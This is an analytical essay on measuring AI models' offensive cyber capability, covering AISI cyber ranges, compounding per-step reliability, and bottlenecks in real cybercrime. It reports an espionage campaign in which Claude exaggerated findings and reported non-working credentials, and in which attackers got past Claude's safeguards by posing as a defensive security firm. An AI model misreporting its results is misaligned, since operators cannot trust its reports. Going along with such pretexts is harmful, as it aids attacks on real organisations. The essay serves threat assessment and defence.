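Models also do better with larger budgets, which testers measure in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Citing Folkerts and colleagues, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. These gains must be in the number of steps completed, not in the chance of success as Anterola and colleagues describe them, because no model had finished the range when Folkerts and colleagues published. A completion rate therefore applies to a model at a particular budget, and a model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with more. The cost is not a serious obstacle for most criminals. AISI puts a 100-million-token run at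 about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download.

### What compounding predicts

If an agent passes every step with the same probability p, it finishes all 32 with probability p^32. It finishes 3% of the time at 90% per step, 38% at 97%, and 72% at 99%. Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack.

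The same assumption also predicts how far the agent gets on average. If a run ends at the first failure, then

average steps completed = p + p² + ... + p^32

So from a model's average one can work out p, and then check whether the model finishes as often as that p predicts.

| Model | Average steps | Implied reliability per step | Predicted finishes | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 63% | Almost none | 0 of 10 |
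| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 92.3% | 8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (first version) | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The last three models made 30 attempts between them. Equal reliability at every step predicts about 11 finishes, but there were only five. A shortfall that large would happen about once in a hundred times by chance. (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* credits GPT-5.5 with three finishes instead of two, which would make it about once in 40.)

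One possible reason is that these agents tend to fail at a few hard steps well into the attack. Suppose Mythos Preview always passed every step except the 19th, which it passed 30% of the time. It would then average 22.2 steps and finish 3 runs in 10, almost exactly as observed. The real failures surely didn't all happen at one step. Some runs may also have ended because the agent ran out of tokens, not because it failed a step.

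According to Anterola and colleagues, Folkerts and colleagues identified lateral movement and exfiltration as the range's bottlenecks for agents. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that GLM-5.2 could have either lacked the skill for a particular step or been bad at sustaining a long plan. In the second case, the difficulty would come from the attack's length, so removing one hard step would help only a little.

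A model can fail a test before it reaches the stage the test is meant to examine. Mythos Preview did this in its first attempts at another AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the equipment, so its failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

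### Does it matter where the failures fall?

Small gains at many easy steps can raise an agent's success rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on how its failures are spread across the steps. Suppose two agents each finish a 32-step attack 38% of the time. The first passes each step 97% of the time. If AI progress cuts its failure rate from 3% to 1% on 24 of the steps, its success rate on the whole attack rises to 62%. The second passes each of 31 easy steps 99.9% of the time and the remaining step only 39% of the time. Making it perfect at all 31 easy steps raises its success rate on the whole attack only to 39%.

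The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the even-failure model. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−task length / half-life)

An agent that succeeds at a 20-hour task 30% of the time has a half-life of 11.5 hours, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a half-life of 27 hours. When the half-life doubles, the new success rate is the square root of the old one, so 30% becomes 55%.

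AISI's estimates of time horizons are consistent with this. A time horizon is the length of task, in expert hours, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If the failure rate is constant, the horizon for 80% reliability is always 32% of the horizon for 50% reliability, so both must grow at the same pace. In November 2025, AISI estimated that both were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This is weak support because the two horizons would also grow together under any other model that keeps their ratio fixed.

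A constant failure rate across many tasks can also hide hard steps within individual tasks. Suppose every hour of work has the same small chance of containing a step the agent can't do at all. Across a large collection of tasks, success will fall smoothly with length, as Ord's formula predicts. But on any particular task the agent will always succeed or always fail, and help with the easy steps won't change the outcome. Repeated runs on one range are therefore better evidence of whether such help matters than an average over many tasks. The results from The Last Ones fit hard steps somewhat better than a constant failure rate, but 30 attempts can't rule out a mixture of the two.

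### Every completed run

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy is a company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

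| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired or built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

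AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this among the reasons why the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The error made little difference if the models would nearly always have found another way, but if it spared them a step that they would have passed half the time, their true success rate would be about 50%.

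After twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate for this setup could still be as low as 74%, by the method that Anterola and colleagues use for The Last Ones. Even a 74% success rate on a 32-step attack would require about 99% reliability per step.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is hard to explain as a small improvement at every step. Suppose the older model's true success rate was 5% and the newer one's was 95%, again with 32 equally difficult steps. The failure rate per step would have to fall from 8.9% to 0.16%, a factor of more than 50. It is easier to imagine that the older model lacked some ability the attack required, as in the weakest-link model.

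Other tests show a smaller jump between the same two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, includes scenarios in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Neither model solved any of the challenges built from real software and hardware at the highest difficulty level.

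### Can a range test the product rule?

Suppose that 8 of 10 runs pass the first step, 6 of those 8 pass the second and 3 of those 6 pass the third. Multiplying 8/10, 6/8 and 3/6 gives 3/10, which is the share of runs that finished. When the rates come from the same runs, their product always equals the completion rate, because each fraction's numerator cancels the next one's denominator.

A more informative test would start fresh agents at each stage, multiply the stages' success rates, and compare the product with the success rate of agents that attempt the whole attack. If the whole attack succeeded less often than the product implies, the earlier stages would be hurting agents' chances in later ones, for example by using up their budget or making them lose track of their plan. If it succeeded more often, what agents learned early might be helping them later.

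Irregular's results come closest to this comparison. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges (91%) at least once, but averaged 59% on the full scenarios. A chain of five or six stages, each with a 91% success rate, would give about the same figure. This similarity is only suggestive, because counting challenges solved at least once overstates how often the model succeeds on a single try, and the full scenarios aren't made up of the 22 challenges.

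### A sevenfold gap

The clearest apparent conflict between a chain and a range is in the paper by Anterola and colleagues. For capable criminal groups that try to take over a large company's network, they multiply these conditional stage probabilities:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The stages are Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration and Impact. (Reconnaissance has a probability of 1.) But when they estimate the harm from an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview, they give the same kind of attack a 60% chance of success, because Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. They say both numbers estimate the same quantity and call the sevenfold difference "an open modelling question".

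Using a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60% would lower the paper's total by less than a quarter, from $68 billion to $52 billion. The paper assumes that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year to the 50,000 ransomware and takeover attacks on large companies, and that each success costs $4 million. At a 60% success rate, these attempts cause $12 billion of harm, and a similar calculation for data theft adds $6 billion. At 8.4%, the two together would cause about $2.5 billion. Most of the rest of the total comes from phishing and fraud, which don't depend on either rate.

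Anterola and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because they borrowed the stage probabilities from a model of a different attack, ransomware against small companies. The experts in that model expected AI to help most with Initial Access and Execution, but the bottlenecks on the range were Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. When they vary the probabilities of those last two stages, they get products between about 5% and 12%. Even if both stages were certain to succeed, the product would be only 15%, so this mismatch can't be the main reason for the gap.

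A larger part of the gap comes from comparing attackers without AI to an AI. The seven probabilities are identical to the ransomware model's baseline values, which assume no useful help from AI. The model also has estimates for attackers whose AI has saturated the model's two benchmarks, and using the simulated experts' most likely values for them doubles the product to 17%.

The chain and the range also cover different parts of an attack. The agent starts the range with initial access, so that stage shouldn't count in the comparison. The range ends once the agent controls the network, so encrypting the victim's data (Impact) shouldn't count either. Execution arguably doesn't belong, since an agent with a foothold can already run commands.

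| Chain | Product | How many times higher the range's 60% is |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 8.4% | 7.2 |
| With estimates for attackers who have AI | 17% | 3.5 |
| Also without Initial Access | 22% | 2.7 |
| Also without Impact | 27% | 2.2 |
| Also without Execution | 45% | 1.3 |

These adjustments are rough, and some of the errors make the product too high. Anterola and colleagues say that they took the values phase for phase, but their chain omits two stages of the ransomware model, Discovery (85%) and Command and Control (90%). With these included, the printed product would be 6.4%, and the last row of the table would be 34%. The estimates with AI may also be too high for Mythos Preview, since it had not been shown to solve every task in both benchmarks.

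The 60% is also uncertain because it comes from 6 finishes in 10 attempts. The true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, a range that includes both 34% and 45%. The size of the gap also depends on the model. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs, 3.6 times the printed product, and GPT-5.5 finished 20%, 2.4 times the product.

Retries could explain the remaining difference. An agent on the range can usually try again after a failure until its tokens run out. The experts' figure of 71% for Lateral Movement presumably allows for some retries, but by an intruder who might get caught. One more try, independent of the first and with no risk of getting caught, would raise the chance of success at that stage to 92% and the 45% in the last row to 57%.

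The absence of defenders has a similar effect, because the stage probabilities for real companies include the chance that someone notices the intruder. Dependence between stages probably also lowers the product. The borrowed values are based largely on statistics about companies in general, whereas every run on the range attacks the same weak network. In the earlier example of mixed targets, attackers succeeded at 59% of the weak companies but 30% of all companies, and the product of the average rates was even lower.

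So the two numbers measure different things and give no reason to doubt the product rule. But these explanations worsen another conflict in the paper. In its table of baseline harm, the same kind of attack succeeds 50% of the time without AI. If the printed product describes attackers without AI, as the match with the ransomware model's baseline implies, then the paper gives two success rates for them that differ by a factor of six. Anterola and colleagues chose the values in that table to add up to $500 billion of cybercrime a year, so the 50% isn't a measurement. Dividing 0.6 by that 50% gives an efficacy uplift of 1.2, while dividing it by the product gives about 7.

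### What changes when somebody is watching

AISI writes that it can't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools and doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alert. Zero Energy has better security controls, which partly addresses this limitation, but it doesn't show what happens when defenders respond during the attack.

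The risk of detection accumulates over a long attack, just as the risk of failure does. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its runs on an undefended network. If defenders have a 2% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps, its success rate falls to 31%. If the chance is 5% per step, the rate falls to 12%, not far above the product that Anterola and colleagues calculated. A defence that looks weak at any single step could therefore stop most of the intrusions that the agent would otherwise complete.

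The time an attack takes also matters. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their completion rates are identical. But if defenders had a 5% chance of catching an intruder in each hour, an attack that took GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours would escape notice about 45% of the time, and one that took GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. The fastest run, at just over five hours, would have a 76% chance of escaping notice. Greater speed could therefore help an attacker considerably against a real security team, even if it didn't raise the success count on the range.

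There is little evidence yet about how well automated defenders would do. Alias Robotics, which develops such systems, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that when its defender changed a network's rules during an attack, the attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the network and the defender.

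AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. An agent on such a range may avoid noisy shortcuts that carry no penalty on The Last Ones. Working quietly might take more steps and more hours, and each extra step or hour would give the defenders another chance to catch it.

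## What do real attacks show about which stages limit harm?

A cyber range exercise ends when the agent controls the network. A criminal who gets that far still has to turn the access into money, and some of the best studies of cybercrime from the early 2010s found that this last stage limited criminals the most.

### Stolen passwords and the people who move the money

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that the hard part of robbing an American's bank account was moving the money somewhere the bank couldn't recover it from, and that getting the password was easy. They inferred this from banks' refund guarantees. US rules limited a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks promised to refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any dishonest customer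 could send their own money to a second account, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks could afford their guarantee only if they could usually reverse such transfers.

Thieves therefore relied on money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing this is a real job. In a typical case, a thief sent $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who kept $900 and forwarded $8,100 through a service such as Western Union, where payments can't be reversed. When the victim complained, the bank took the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule lost $8,100, which the thief kept.

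Thieves had far more stolen banking passwords than mules to move the money. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, said most of them made only one transfer, so that network alone could have used up about 300,000 mules a year. The technology company Cisco estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1. Stealing in small sums wouldn't have helped much. Taking $10,000 in $10 transfers requires 1,000 successes in a row, and for even a 50% chance of that, each transfer has to escape notice more than 99.9% of the time.

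Florêncio and Herley had already named mule recruitment as the bottleneck in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010). But their case is mostly inference, because nobody had counted the thefts that failed for lack of a mule. They also note that sellers offered stolen passwords for 5% of the account balance or less, which suggests that emptying the account was the valuable skill. However, they admit that no published study had documented a completed sale, and the sellers may have been lying about what they had.

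The argument covers only US consumers. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and mid-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses. His objection is more relevant to who loses the money than to what limits the thieves. In five thefts from small organisations that Florêncio and Herley list, the thieves took about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

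If the supply of mules limits the number of thefts, AI that doubles the supply of stolen passwords leaves that number unchanged, as in the capacity model. Thieves could use the extra passwords to choose richer accounts, but these were not worth much more to them, because they liked to keep each transfer just under $10,000, the amount above which banks had to file a report. A chatbot that could recruit mules but not hack might have increased these thefts more than an expert hacking agent, since recruitment consists largely of persuading strangers to accept a fake job.

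Ransomware gangs largely avoid this bottleneck because the victim sends the money, usually in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. The victim's willingness to pay may limit them instead.

### Three banks behind the spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for bottlenecks in a different business, the sale of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software through spam. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam and traced them to 45 sales programs and store brands. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, 56 went through and 49 arrived. They used the card records to identify which bank had handled the money for the seller.

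Only 13 banks appeared in the 76 authorised purchases, and three of them served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, measured by volume of spam rather than sales. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the names. But a spammer could buy a new domain name for under a dollar, while a new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to set up. In another four months of purchases, the researchers found only one new bank.

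Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. A partial test soon followed, when companies whose products the sellers were copying began buying from the sellers to identify their banks and complaining to Visa and Mastercard. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a bank that received a complaint had to contest it, stop the sales or face escalating fines.

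In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs through this period. Each time a merchant account stopped being used, they checked what happened to their next purchase from the same program.

| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
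| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Going by these numbers alone, complaints mostly made sellers change banks. The difference between 18% and 21% could easily be chance. The campaign against pirated software did better. In that campaign, 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further purchases, compared with 8 of 44 accounts without complaints. This was probably because the campaign went after every program and each new account they opened.

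The sellers' own messages are more persuasive. One program that sold software told its advertisers it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all such programs had closed. A pharmacy program began asking new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy and colleagues didn't measure total sales, but some sellers clearly lost a lot of business because they lost their payment accounts.

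Some of the sellers who survived stopped selling the products of companies that complained. Others disguised their pharmacy sales as groceries or cosmetics, and in the last eight months of the study almost half of the pharmacy transactions had the wrong category code. McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, describes payment processors sharing blacklists that block test purchases and let real customers through.

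Mules and merchant accounts limit crime in different ways, so the two studies have different implications for AI that helps only with the early steps. A mule could handle about one transfer, no matter how many passwords the criminals had. One merchant account can take many orders, so more persuasive spam would have sold more pills for as long as the account stayed open. Payment was the bottleneck in spam in the sense that defenders could do the most damage there for the least money. This kind of bottleneck may not limit an attacker whom nobody is trying to stop.

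### Where attackers use AI

Neither study involved AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines how attackers use it, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts that left enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so it is not random. It also excludes attackers Anthropic didn't catch and those who used only other companies' models. Summarising each account's activity and extracting the techniques gave 13,873 recorded actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in ATT&CK at the time.

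| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of all the recorded actions. Adding privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact brings the total to 8.7%.

The most common techniques stayed much the same throughout the year, with a slight shift towards work inside networks. Between the first six months and the second, tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose much more, from 33% to 56%, but Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain some of the increase. The rating adds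 points for the attacker, the AI's contribution and the impact, and doesn't estimate whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues explain that the points aren't multiplied because that would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet.

The table counts uses of AI, not what attackers could have done without it, so it doesn't show that AI helps them most with tools and evasion. An attacker who asks for malware that is already available on a criminal forum saves a few hours, but AI makes the whole attack possible for someone who could never have moved through the network alone.

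Some of the pattern may also come from attacks that ended early. In the small-company ransomware chain, only about 18 attempts in 100 reach lateral movement. If each account had made one such attempt and used AI at every stage it reached, lateral movement would appear in about 18% of accounts even if AI were equally useful at every stage. The actual figure is lower, at 6.5%, so attackers may have found AI less useful there, or Claude may have refused more often. To measure uplift, Anthropic would need to know how far similar attackers got without AI, which it can't learn from its own records.

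The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Guru and colleagues treat using AI for lateral movement as the clearest sign of a dangerous user. But their scoring gives extra weight to activities like lateral movement, which may explain part of the gap.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That work included the stages that were rare among the banned accounts. Claude found and exploited flaws,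 tested stolen credentials, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and look around inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise about 25 break-ins at once.

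In practice the number would have been lower, because the operators couldn't trust Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated them. It reported credentials that didn't work, and some of its supposedly important discoveries were public information. Somebody had to check the results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking hardly existed as a stage before AI took over the other stages.

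Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers broke into about one target in six. We can't calculate an efficacy uplift from this rate, because nobody outside the group knows how often it breaks into such targets without AI. The evidence for volume uplift is better, though still indirect. The AI worked on several targets in parallel and sent thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, which no human team could do. The attackers used mostly ordinary open-source tools and wrote their own software to coordinate them.

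Using a commercial AI also added a stage where the attackers could fail. They had to get Claude's help by posing as a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. This worked for a while, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned their accounts. Attackers who run an open model on their own machines don't face this stage.

By the following year, this way of working had spread from state groups to ordinary criminals and lone individuals, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the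 work. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. People still set targets and reviewed what the AI had taken.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show what a typical criminal can do. But AI did work late in the chain in these cases, which the 2025 and early 2026 figures might have led readers to discount. Still, thieves who extort their victims earn no more from a faster theft unless more victims pay.

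### Have attacks increased?

For much of 2026, the expected surge in attacks didn't come. In late September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave that warning in early November, experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found.

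Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capabilities. Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gained a foothold for later use.

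These reports don't necessarily conflict. The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays flat, if attackers use AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out without it. The total can also rise substantially and still lag far behind the number of newly discovered flaws.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, a full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring figure. Each report concerns a successful intrusion, but the count doesn't distinguish minor leaks from serious thefts or show how far the attackers went.

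### Four explanations for the rise

The simplest explanation is that AI reduced the effort needed for the easy stages and attackers made more attempts. This fits the NCSC's description of old weaknesses and familiar tools. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

AI may also have started to help at the hard stages. The newest models completed AISI's hardest range in every run that finished, and in December AISI published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But Anthropic found no use of its strongest models in the cyber operations it disrupted up to August, and the attackers managed with weaker ones. Strong models could still have contributed to the rise in the autumn, but the NCSC's remarks about cheap open models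 suggest that most attackers didn't need them.

A third possibility is that companies are finding and reporting more of the breaches that were always happening. Months of official warnings would encourage them to look. A single break-in can also produce many reports. If each of the 200 customers in the ShinyHunters case had reported its own loss, that one intrusion would have produced as many reports as Japan received in a month that spring.

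Finally, the rise may reflect a temporary lag in defence. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and many organisations have left basic weaknesses open for years. During safety tests over the summer, AI models from four companies got into real systems, mostly through simple means such as exposed credentials. Organisations can fix weaknesses like these, and attacks that depend on them should then succeed less often.

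The explanations can all be partly true, and we can't tell how much each contributes from the total number of breaches alone. If breaches rise eightfold, attackers could have made eight times as many attempts with the same success rate, or four times as many with twice the success rate. Other data could help distinguish these cases.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Attacks on decoy systems rise, but the share of footholds that lead to control of the network doesn't |
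| Help at the hard stages | A larger share of footholds leads to control of the network, even at companies with good security |
| Better reporting | Reports of unrelated incidents, such as lost laptops, rise too, and decoy systems see no more attacks than before |
| A lag in defence | Attempts stay frequent but succeed less often as companies fix old weaknesses |

The decoys would have to stay the same from year to year, so that a change in the number of attacks reflected the attackers and not the target. The share of footholds that lead further could fall even while AI is helping every experienced group at the hard stages, if AI also brings in many novices who get into a network and then get stuck. Investigators would therefore have to compare similar attackers and similar victims over time.

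Ransomware payments would test whether the extra intrusions bring attackers more money. Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million. If successful attacks doubled and victims kept paying as often and as much as before, yearly payments would reach about $1.6 billion. If payments stayed near $813 million despite the doubling, something after the break-in would be limiting the gangs' income. The gangs might be attacking smaller companies, running out of negotiators, or meeting more victims who refuse to pay. The share of victims who pay and the average payment would help distinguish these explanations.

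However, harm could rise even if total ransom payments stayed flat. In the small-company ransomware model, about four fifths of the damage is recovery costs, which victims bear whether or not they pay the ransom. If attacks doubled while total ransoms stayed the same, the damage in that model would rise by about 80%.
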